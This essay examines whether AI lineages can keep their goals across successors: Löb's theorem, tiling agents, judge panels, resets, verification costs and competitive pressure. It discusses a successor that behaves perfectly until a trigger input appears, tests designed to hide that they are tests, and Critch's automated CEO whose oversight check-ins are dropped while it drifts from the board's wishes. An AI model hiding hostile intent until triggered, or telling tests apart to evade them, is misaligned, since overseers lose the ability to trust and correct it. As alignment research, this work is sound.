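Once the theory exists, checking a successor may take very few resources compared with what an agent has to lose. A thousand years after the first superhuman AI, for example, agents might take stars apart for energy. Such an agent might need only one joule to verify a successor, about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A hostile successor could destroy vastly more than that, so even ten times the checking the agent considers necessary would use little energy by comparison.

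The one-joule figure is a guess, but the argument works even if it is far too low. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ joules every second. If an agent with a similar star used a billion joules on verification in each of a billion generations, the star would emit the total in less than three billionths of a second. The agent could therefore repeat the verification in every generation without the energy use mattering in practice.

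The agent may be limited by time or knowledge rather than energy, though. A check that uses one joule can still take time, and more energy doesn't help if the agent doesn't know what to look for. The estimate assumes that the agent already has a complete theory of the kind of mind it is checking, and critics doubt that such a theory would keep up with ever more capable designs.

Indifferent agents also have to guard against hostile successors, though they might look only for signs of sabotage. If an agent can detect hostile plans only by understanding a successor's final goals, this narrower check needs nearly the same tools as a full check of those goals, so indifference saves little work.

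*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's prospects alongside more powerful AI, applies similar reasoning to a civilization of AIs. If the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended drift in all their descendants, even a slight concern for humanity would last indefinitely. Competing lineages might be competent enough to do this but not coordinated enough.

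### Storing a goal without loss

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information. Institutions run by such systems could then pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

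An institution with AGI could store whole minds and consult them, which would preserve much more than writing does. People can still read the Bible, but they cannot ask the people who wrote it about moral problems that arose later. The stored minds might include emulations (detailed simulations of particular human brains) and AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted in a wide range of difficult cases.

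Digital storage can make copying errors extremely rare. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage, a majority of five copies is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. More efficient codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while increasing the data by only a small constant factor. Storing copies in many places also protects a goal from local disasters.

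Errors during computation can accumulate from one step to the next. To limit this, an institution can run each step on several machines and use the most common answer as the input to the next step. If using m machines reduces a step's chance of failure to rᵐ, for some r below 1, then the chance that at least one of w steps fails is about w × rᵐ. As w grows, m has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of w to keep this chance constant. A lineage that increases its total computation from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations therefore needs about twice as many machines per step.

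This cost does recur, because the extra machines keep running. But a lineage that doesn't try to preserve its goals also needs reliable computers, and ordinary hardware makes so few mistakes that engineers rarely use extra machines to correct them, so the careful lineage would have little to add. Formation Research, an organization that studies how features of society could become permanent, accepts the claim about error correction but notes that nobody has worked on it explicitly since. Its own proposals concern only roughly human-level systems.

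Digital minds also don't grow old. A government that depends on people has to replace its leaders, and each new leader may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, so the effect may be modest. Still, an AI lineage never has to replace a member because of its age, so it can keep a design for as long as that design remains competitive.

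### Storing a goal and staying faithful to it

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from running a program correctly. An agent that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought, and this may change what it wants. The meaning of a goal can also shift when the agent revises the concepts in it. For example, once an agent that wants as many living people as possible can copy and pause minds, it has to decide whether a paused copy counts as a living person.

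This problem would mostly disappear if an agent's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking. Suppose one component assigns a value to every possible outcome, while others predict what will happen and plan what to do. The agent could keep improving its predictions and plans without changing the goal component. To create a successor, it would copy the goal component into the new design and check that every bit was the same. Once an agent had developed such an architecture, it could preserve any goal with almost no further effort.

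It is far from certain that powerful minds will work this way. Human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and current AI systems are no more neatly organized. Training can also give a system aims that differ from what its designers called its goal.

Even a truly separate goal component would depend on the rest of the mind for its meaning. If a new design represents the world differently, the same file could lead to different behavior, much as the same word can mean different things in two languages. The agent would have to keep the relevant concepts fixed or translate the goal for each new design. Translation might take little work, but the agent would have to repeat it and check the result in every generation.

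### Judges, resets and votes

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards for agents whose goals may shift as they learn. One is to store a mind that holds the goal and restart it from its original state whenever a difficult question comes up. The restarted mind has had no time to drift, and it learns only what it needs to decide the case before giving its opinion. The institution can restart several copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss their conclusions.

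The same procedure can reveal drift in other agents. If a fresh copy hears an accurate summary of a more experienced copy's current goals and firmly rejects those goals, the experienced copy may have drifted. Another warning sign is that the judge's verdict depends on the order of the arguments.

Judges of this kind could make successors easier to verify. An institution with a complicated goal would only have to show that each new system can predict reasonably well what the judges would say and is motivated to act accordingly, not that it understands the whole goal. The system can ask the judges when it is unsure. The institution can then interpret the goal in one place and use roughly the same test of loyalty whatever the goal is. This is a good example of amortization, although distant parts of the institution would have to wait for answers, and a single source of interpretation could fail.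 Using several sources that settle their disagreements in advance would reduce the risk of failure.

An agent doing routine work that doesn't require a long memory can return to a well-tested state after each task. This gives it little time to drift and lets testers concentrate on short inputs. An agent doing research may have to think about a problem for much longer, but copies of it that have spent less time on the problem can examine each new idea or design before anyone uses it.

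The remaining safeguard is to put important decisions to a vote. Suppose 11 judges each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are, and the chance of this is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

which is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. With 21 judges, the chance falls to about one in 740,000.

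Votes like these could meet the requirement that a lineage's total costs and risks both stay finite over all generations. Suppose the lineage holds one vote per generation, starting with 11 judges and adding more in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations, which gives about 65 judges after a million generations. The chance that any vote ever goes wrong then stays below 0.1%. If the lineage's resources grow at a steady rate, the panel uses a rapidly shrinking fraction of them.

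### When the judges share a mistake

This result depends on the judges being independent, and independence is hard to get from copies of the same mind. If 11 identical judges consider the same evidence in the same way, they all reach the same verdict, so the majority is wrong as often as a single judge, 10% of the time.

This calculation no longer holds if the judges share even a small weakness. Suppose each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but 1% of cases contain something that misleads all of them. The chance of a wrong majority among 11 judges is then about 1.02%, 34 times as high as before, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 1%. If one such decision per generation can change the lineage's goals, the sum of the risks across generations is no longer finite.

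Varying the order of the evidence helps with mistakes that depend on order, but not with a flaw in the stored mind. The lineage could use judges with different origins, though it would then have to verify that each kind understands the goal. A hostile rival might also search for arguments that mislead every judge, and the dangerous 1% of cases would then come up more often than they would by chance.

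Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes for drift that is effectively random. For systematic problems, they expect an institution to find the cause and modify the design in most cases. If it cannot, it can choose a safe but not ideal option and keep its systems away from whatever caused the trouble. In the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress altogether. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal sources of drift if it wanted to.

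An institution without rivals might tolerate these restrictions, but they could ruin one that has to compete. A lineage that avoids every idea its judges cannot handle may miss designs that let its rivals grow faster.

The safeguards also have running costs. If one decision in a thousand goes to a panel of 11 judges instead of a single agent, and all decisions take equal effort, the ten extra judges increase total thinking by 1%. Agents that reset have to relearn whatever they lose. A judge from an early generation has more to learn each time because the world has changed more since its creation. A longer education also gives it more opportunities to drift. If these costs stay at a constant fraction of the lineage's resources, they do the same damage as any other recurring cost.

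### Testing a more capable successor

Resets and votes mainly keep an existing design faithful to its goals, but to stay competitive, a lineage has to pass those goals to new designs. An agent that tests a copy of itself is as capable as the copy, so it can recognize any clue that would reveal the test and design the test to leave the copy unsure whether it is being tested. It can also hold thousands of conversations with copies under different conditions and examine their internal computations as they answer.

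A more capable successor might notice clues that its testers miss. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each successor only slightly more capable than the individual testers, who would work in groups and have more computing power. Testers would still be unable to produce some inputs. For example, nobody may be able to find the factors of a certain very large number, but a successor could easily recognize them if it ever saw them, and could behave perfectly until then. The proposed answers are to supervise the successor whenever something unprecedented appears and to inspect its internals for bad intentions.

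Small steps make each test easier but increase the number of generations. To become a thousand times as capable, a lineage needs 10 generations if it doubles its capability each time, and 73 if it improves by 10% each time. If each generation reduces the lineage's relative size by 1%, it keeps 90% of that size after 10 generations and 48% after 73. A careful lineage could therefore lose more from having to move gradually than from any individual check.

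### When values might settle by default

Extreme stability might not require all these precautions. Finnveden and colleagues describe four conditions that together might stabilize the world's values by default, and they consider the combination "not very unlikely":

1. Technological maturity, after which no new inventions disturb society.
2. Human immortality, which reduces the drift that comes from one human generation replacing another.
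3. A cheap and stable way to align AGI systems with any goal.
4. Equal skill among these systems at gaining resources and influence, whatever their final goals.

The case for a one-time cost is meant to show that alignment with any goal can take few resources, so assuming this adds no support. Assuming equal skill is close to making the strategy-stealing assumption. If both conditions hold, careful agents no longer have a handicap. Immortality matters if humans still make the important decisions, but AI systems need not age. Technological maturity is different because it could stop the losses even if preserving goals always took substantial resources.

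At technological maturity, agents have found almost all useful technology, and new designs bring little gain. In the past, inventions often changed which values could spread. Agriculture brought large groups together and favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Inventions would stop causing such changes once nothing important was left to invent. Agents would also have little reason to redesign themselves. They could keep copying the best design exactly, and an exact copy doesn't need a new theory of its goals.

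A lineage goes through a limited number of generations before maturity, so the total cost is finite even if each generation costs as much as the last. The more generations it needs, the more it loses. Suppose the best possible design is a billion times as efficient as the first, and each generation doubles efficiency. The lineage then reaches maturity in 30 generations. If each generation costs 1% of its relative size, it keeps 74% of that size. If each costs 10%, it keeps only 4%. If the lineage can safely improve by only 10% at a time, it needs 218 generations, and even a 1% cost per generation leaves it with 11%.

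These figures are invented, and nobody knows how close present technology is to its limits. A lineage could nearly disappear long before technology matures, leaving other lineages to share the stable period that follows.

Still, competition might become less dangerous before maturity, because the benefit of each new design shrinks. Suppose resources double every year and a new design would make them grow 1% faster. A careful lineage that takes an extra year to check the design ends up only 0.7% smaller than a rival that adopts it immediately. The careful lineage would have to adopt the design eventually, or the gap would keep growing, but it would have time to check it first. Early on, when a new design might double the rate of growth, the same delay would leave the careful lineage half the size of its rival.

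### Feasibility is not the same as winning

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability is feasible, not that it is likely or that it gives an agent an advantage over its rivals. Their argument concerns well-resourced actors who want to invest in stability, and their claim that an institution could survive for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to establish it. They are most confident about stability on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They write that avoiding changes in values seems quite easy for a civilization that doesn't mind giving up economic growth and technological progress, but a lineage with a growing rival would mind giving these up.

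They also point out that an institution would not have to be perfectly stable at once. It could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to develop methods that would last for centuries. Many of the early expenses, such as reorganizing a government so that it can continuously vet its essential AI systems, are largely fixed. After that, making the institution many times more stable might cost little, although they allow that other factors could make each further improvement more expensive.

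This is probably the most realistic form of amortization, because an agent doesn't have to solve the whole problem before it builds its first successor. In a competition, though, if a lineage postpones the work of preserving its goals, they drift more at the beginning. Waiting works only if its early goals survive until the better methods arrive.

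## Whether one proof can cover every later successor

The most complete way to avoid repeating the work of preserving goals would be to prove one general result. An agent would find a criterion for trustworthy successors, then prove that any successor meeting it will act well and will build only successors that meet it too. As in mathematical induction, the agent would check the first handover, and the proof would cover all later ones. If later redesigns are almost trivial, as the argument for a one-time cost claims, such a proof could be the reason.

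Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The design therefore repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that every property the argument relies on has to repeat, not only the desirable one. For example, if a proof that successors will keep wanting paperclips relies on them reasoning carefully, it also has to show that they will keep reasoning carefully.

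The criterion must be general because an agent cannot foresee each decision a more intelligent successor will make. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Reasoning about a successor under this limit is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win.

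### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this type. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an ingenious but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility (how well it serves the agent's goal on average) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

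Building a successor is one of the actions the agent can consider. If the successor works in the same way, the agent would like to reason that the successor will either take its default action, which is acceptable, or do something it has proved to be at least as good. The difficulty is in inferring that a statement is true because the successor has proved it. People make this inference whenever they rely on a colleague's proof, but an agent that acts only on proofs has to prove that the inference is justified.

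### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any such system T that includes basic arithmetic. It states that if T can prove "if T proves C, then C is true" for some claim C, then T can prove C itself. T can therefore prove that its proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can already prove that claim. A system that could prove this about every claim, including 0 = 1, would prove that 0 = 1.

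The theorem follows from a better-known result by Kurt Gödel, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves that if T proves a claim C, then C is true. Adding the axiom that C is false gives a larger system, which proves that T does not prove C. The new axiom could cause a contradiction only if T proved C, so the larger system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent, so T proves C.

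This prevents the agent from approving its successor:

1. The agent and its successor both accept only proofs in T.
2. The agent does not know what the successor will do, only that the successor will first have proved in T that the action is acceptable.
3. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove in T that every action provably acceptable in T really is acceptable.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves that every possible action is acceptable, including the worst one.
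5. If T proves only true things, it does not prove that, so the agent cannot approve the successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, it applies even to an agent that changes nothing, because leaving its code alone counts as building an identical successor. The agent therefore cannot justify relying on its own future reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares show that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change useful, has the same problem and a second one. The machine cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, it could prove anything and might approve the best possible action by accident, so it cannot prove that any particular change is better than staying as it is.

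A different limit on verification is that no general procedure can determine which programs are safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) develops a limit of this sort for agents that verify each proposed change to themselves, and finds that better measures of success cannot remove it. Restricting the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation avoids the limit. A lineage could accept these restrictions and choose among the designs it can check, though it would miss some good ones. The Löbian obstacle is more troubling because it stops an agent from approving a design as familiar as its own.

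The problem also arises for agents that do not demand proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Economists and computer scientists build most of their models of rational agents on one of the standard logics, so those models are unsuitable for an agent that reasons about itself.

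### A finite supply of trust

The simplest fix is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ assumes that whatever T₆ proves is true, as the argument requires. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven handovers, the newest agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve a successor.

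An agent with n levels of trust can therefore license n successions. Unlike the costs in the product formula, using up these levels takes nothing from the lineage's resources until the levels run out. Suppose again that a lineage needs 30 generations to reach technological maturity if it doubles its efficiency each generation, or 218 if it improves by 10%. If it starts with 100 levels, the faster lineage reaches maturity with 70 left. The slower one runs out of levels after 100 handovers, when it is about 14,000 times as efficient as at the start. It must then stop redesigning itself or build a successor it cannot prove trustworthy.

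But the number of possible handovers need not be small. According to Fallenstein and Soares, one assumption about very large infinite sets implies that all the systems in the sequence are consistent. A designer who trusts T₇ for this reason has the same reason to trust the system numbered 10¹⁰⁰, and a computer can store that number in 42 bytes. A lineage that started there and made a trillion handovers per second would not run out of systems in a trillion trillion years.

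A founder who knows about the problem can thus make the countdown harmless in practice. But an agent that begins with seven levels cannot prove that an eighth would be safe to add. Two agents at the same level also cannot in general trust each other's proofs, however many levels they have, which is a problem for a lineage of many copies working side by side. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this solution satisfactory and hoped it would lead to better ones.

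### Too much trust

One might instead give the agent an axiom that its own system proves only true things. This makes the system inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the consequences with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

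This procrastination paradox can arise without formal logic, whenever an agent trusts its successor enough. It also reveals a flaw in the shortcut of having an agent follow a fixed rule to approve any successor with the same proof checker, without trying to show that the rule serves its goal. An agent can follow such a rule and still put off its task forever. An agent reasoning in ordinary set theory avoids the paradox only because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from justifying waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution has to let agents trust their successors without letting them pass on the work indefinitely.

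### Trust that does not run out

Benja Fallenstein found a way to do this for a restricted class of claims. There is an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true things, in which each system proves that if the next one proves a claim of a particular form, the claim is true. The claim must be that something holds for every number, and a computer must be able to check it for each number separately. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for every t, has this form if the environment is computable. Because the sequence never ends and each agent can trust the next system in it, the lineage can justify any number of redesigns.

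Fallenstein and Soares extend this to goals that discount the future, so the total weight of all later times is finite. An agent can then bound everything that happens after a given date and compare two plans by finite calculations. The method does not cover an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and does not care when they appear. This gap is significant because Christiano's argument that competition favors no final goal concerns agents that care greatly about the distant future. But the discounting can be very gentle. If year t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and the years after the first million still have about a millionth of the total.

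Fallenstein also devised a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same system. Each agent has to prove that its actions are safe for κ steps, where κ is a number it knows almost nothing about. It cannot prove that κ is smaller than any given number, so it cannot plan to misbehave after κ steps. When it considers a successor's proof of safety for κ steps, it relies on only κ − 1 of them. Adding its own step gives the κ steps it had to prove safe.

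Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They built a model of the program's logic inside that same logic, so that a user could go from "this is provable" to "this is true" using an assumption about very large sets. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Fallenstein and Kumar ran into difficulties the theory had not revealed. Building such tools is a one-time cost, but their experience suggests that mathematicians may underestimate it.

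These methods solve the puzzles that motivated them, but *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, calls the available solutions "by no means satisfactory". It adds that success on the standard examples makes the remaining flaws harder to see.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

A person can trust a colleague's reasoning without proving it flawless, and an agent might do the same by using probabilities. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the system gives a claim a probability between 60% and 70%, it is certain that it does so, but it cannot know its own probabilities exactly.

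This small amount of ignorance avoids the usual paradoxes. For example, the system can give probability 1 to the sentence "My probability for this sentence is less than 1" and still believe that this probability is less than 1, provided it also believes that it is above 0.999, above 0.9999, and so on. However, Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox affects this approach in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proof.

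*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns which mathematical claims to believe. The probability it gives a claim works like the market price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with limited risk and a strategy that can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets this condition, called a logical inductor, gradually learns patterns among claims it cannot yet prove.

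By day n, such a reasoner is nearly certain that its own axioms lead to no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even if that length grows enormously fast with n. It learns the same about any other consistent system, including ones stronger than its own, whereas an agent with levels of trust can vouch only for weaker systems. But a consistent system can still prove false statements, so the reasoner can be confident that a system is consistent without being confident in everything it proves.

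A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a claim a probability above 70%, it now gives the claim at least about 70%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this holds only when the reasoner sees its future beliefs with limited precision. If it knew them exactly, it could not reason sensibly about a sentence like "Tomorrow you will give this sentence less than 50%".

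These results are still a weak basis for an entire lineage. They concern an algorithm's trust in its own later states, not in a new design, and the algorithm does not make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. A lineage facing competition might therefore lose before its trust became reliable.

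#### Decisions about later decisions

Demski and colleagues turn from beliefs to decisions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch proofs that certain agents would see no advantage in modifying themselves. Their first agent starts by choosing a plan that covers every situation. For any plan that includes modifying itself, another plan produces the same outward behavior without the modification. If outcomes depend only on behavior, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, this agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot predict.

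A second agent decides one situation at a time, which is more realistic but creates coordination problems. Suppose it has to choose a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too and gets $5. To prove that this agent would trust itself, Demski and colleagues first have to assume that it avoids such failures. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then explore weaker ones.

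The assumption that only behavior matters also limits how far the results apply to competing lineages. It excludes any environment that penalizes an agent for running on one kind of processor instead of another, but competition penalizes agents this way if one processor is faster. A proof that an agent has no reason to change itself does not help a lineage that has to change its design to keep up.

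### What a general proof would leave to do

All this work concerns trust in a successor's reasoning and assumes that the goal is already stated precisely. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a mathematical definition of its expected utility, which it uses in its proofs. An agent whose goal emerged from training has no such definition, and Löb's theorem is irrelevant to how it might find one or inspect a successor that learned its goals the same way. Computers can already check proofs about real software, but only for properties that someone has written down.

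Even with a precise goal, a general theorem would leave some work for each generation. The theorem would establish that any successor meeting the criterion is trustworthy, but the agent would still have to show that a particular design meets it. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, this means examining the successor's code and proving that its default action is good enough. How much work remains depends on how closely new designs resemble old ones. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving AI to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time, in which case much of the previous demonstration would carry over.

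Agents may also settle for good evidence instead of proof. Fallenstein and Soares thought proofs would remain useful where an agent needs very high confidence in its successor's code. In a later paper, summarized in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they considered it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. An agent that accepts this may never face the Löbian obstacle in its original form, but it must keep the remaining errors from adding up over the generations.

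To keep the total risk of losing its goals below about 1% over a billion generations, a lineage would need a risk of one in 100 billion at each handover. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion independent trials of each successor without a failure. With a general proof, the main risk is a mistake in the axioms or the theorem, and that risk counts only once for the whole lineage.

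An indifferent agent also faces the Löbian obstacle, even though it cares less about goals. It wants its successors to be powerful, so it has to trust them to reason well about how to gain power, and if it insists on proof, Löb's theorem limits it in the same way. However, it can more easily do without proof, because competition tends to remove successors that reason badly but not those that reason well in pursuit of a slightly different goal.

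## Why the cost might return with each new design

Even with a general theorem, the work of checking each new design may never become trivial, because successors improve along with the agents that check them. Goal preservation would then be asymptotically difficult, meaning that however advanced agents became, each new kind of successor would require new ideas and a substantial part of their resources.

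### A problem that grows with the solver

Goal preservation might take even a vastly superhuman mind more than five minutes, because the problem changes with the mind being designed. A superintelligent agent wants to build another superintelligence, probably one more capable than itself. It could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to give a human-sized mind any goal it liked, but that doesn't show it could do the same for a superintelligence as quickly.

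The total cost stays limited if the lineage's capacity grows by a larger factor each generation than the work of checking a successor does. If the work grows faster, checking eventually becomes impossible. Suppose the first check takes 10% of the lineage's resources, and each generation capacity grows tenfold while the work grows twelvefold. Thirteen generations later, a check would take more resources than the lineage has.

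Nobody knows how fast the work will grow, but there is some reason for pessimism if the agents are neural networks. An agent that doesn't know how the numbers inside it produce its goals could study itself with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's computations are doing. These tools will presumably improve, but designs will also change, and tools that explain one kind of network may be of little use on its replacement. If each new design also comes from training rather than a blueprint the agent understands, the agent has to start investigating again.

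New designs might keep requiring adaptations forever, even if each needs only an adaptation of the existing theory, as the argument for a one-time cost holds. Suppose the original theory took 30% of a generation's resources and each adaptation takes 0.3%. If only ten kinds of mind ever need an adaptation, the lineage loses about 3% more in total. If every generation needs one, the lineage's relative size halves about every 230 generations.

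No single procedure can tell which of all possible designs are safe, and checking even simple kinds of network can be hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result about feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. Deciding whether such a network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is a worst-case result, so restricted systems may still be easy to check.

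*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align an arbitrary system afterwards. This would limit a careful lineage to designs with guarantees, while an indifferent rival could use any design that works. If this wider choice lets the rival grow 1% more per generation, the careful lineage bears a recurring cost of about 1%, even if its checks use no resources.

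### Why new territory rewards haste

New designs may also increase the loss from waiting for a check, because haste is most rewarding where checking is hardest. Haste probably brings the largest gains at the edge of unclaimed resources or of a new class of ideas, and some of these edges are unlike any the agents have met before. A lineage that has settled a thousand similar star systems presumably knows how its successors will behave in the next one. A completely new kind of mind may offer much larger gains, but the lineage has no experience of how such minds come to have their goals, and it may find it harder to coordinate with them.

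Suppose a lineage lives where resources double every hundred years, and checking a familiar design takes a month. Waiting for the check leaves the lineage 0.06% smaller than a rival that doesn't wait. Now suppose a new region opens where resources double every six months, but only a new kind of successor can use them, and checking this successor takes three months. A lineage that waits ends up with 29% less of the region than a rival that doesn't. The check takes three times as long, but the loss is about 500 times as large.

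A few boundaries like this could do as much damage as hundreds of ordinary generations. If each new region grows much larger than the last, and lineages enter it in proportion to their size, five new regions would reduce the careful lineage to 0.18 times its rival's size. The total loss would still be finite if the supply of new territory ran out. But the supply might last a very long time, because territory that looks exhausted to one kind of agent may offer plenty to a more sophisticated kind. Nobody has tested any of this or knows how many boundaries remain.

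### Faster checks in a faster race

A lineage's tools should become faster as its members become more capable, so a check that takes a month at first might eventually take a second. This does not help if rivals speed up at the same rate, because the disadvantage depends on how long the check takes relative to the time in which resources double.

Suppose the indifferent lineage's first generation takes 12 months, and the careful lineage's takes 13 because of a check. The check lengthens every generation by a twelfth, however short generations become. Each lineage must finish one successor before starting the next, and its generations shorten only through its own progress. The table shows how far the careful lineage has come when the indifferent lineage finishes its twentieth generation.

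| Change in length from one generation to the next | Time the rival takes for 20 generations | Generations the careful lineage has finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 18 |
| 10% shorter | 8.8 years | 15 |
| Half as long | 2 years | 3 |

In the last case, the rival's twentieth generation lasts about a minute, and the careful lineage would need only five seconds to check a successor at that stage. But the careful lineage is still far from that stage, because its first check put it a month behind, and more of the rival's generations fit into a month as they get shorter.

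The length of a generation cannot keep halving forever, and whatever limits it may not limit checking, which would favor the careful lineage. If a new design requires new chips and factories, a generation might never take less than six months, while a check that needs only computation could shrink to an hour. The delay would then be about 0.02% of a generation. Better tools solve the problem of delay if they speed up checking more than everything else.

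Some kinds of checking are hard to speed up. A lineage may need to watch a successor for months to see how its goals develop, or rely on slow judges. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the judges are human. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They conclude that alignment requires ongoing maintenance, and that any fixed amount of oversight eventually becomes too little as the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can check.

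The limit on human time applies most directly to the first few generations, when people may still be doing the checking. AI systems that check their own successors do not face this limit, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

### Check-ins that are easy but too slow

Agents may abandon a check under competitive pressure even if the check never becomes harder to do. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in a company when software takes over the work of managers. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and the automated ones eventually form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. RAAPs are processes, such as competitive pressure to produce, that continue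 no matter which agents carry out each step.

In the discussion that followed, Critch added a story about one company's automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the directors, and their corrections keep it closer to what they want. Then the board realizes that these alignment check-ins are slowing the company down, and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board wants speed. The boards of all the companies wish the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

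Christiano thought this executive was a clear case of misalignment, since it keeps the directors happy while moving further from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and he warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. If each of a million steps preserves 99.99% of something, almost nothing is left at the end (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

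#### Two cultures

Critch's second example concerns two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture emerges that cares more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture comes to dominate A and makes it more productive, until A threatens B's position. By then A's leaders have little power to stop the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. These small advantages add up over time, and people eventually lose control of both cultures.

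Christiano asked why the subculture would win in the first place. People in B who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future, so what exactly gives power-seekers their lead? He considered several candidates:

- The subculture may be willing to use AI that doesn't reliably do what its owners want, while B is not. But Critch had stipulated that the subculture's technology is aligned with it.
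- The subculture can invest nearly everything, while B spends something on people alive today. Christiano thought this advantage too small, because B could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life with a small fraction of its initial wealth. As a rough illustration, he estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.
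- Groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values, as the computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested.

Critch's answer was closest to the last of these. People in B who want influence often find it easiest to copy the subculture or invest in it. This spreads the subculture's ways of working, and organizations that all seek power have many opportunities to cooperate. Christiano replied that this explains how the subculture keeps a lead but not how it gets one. He also doubted that organizations devoted to production would cooperate better than the countries they belong to. An American manufacturer that gives its methods to Chinese competitors does worse than one that sells them, so competition should drive out the firm that gives them away.

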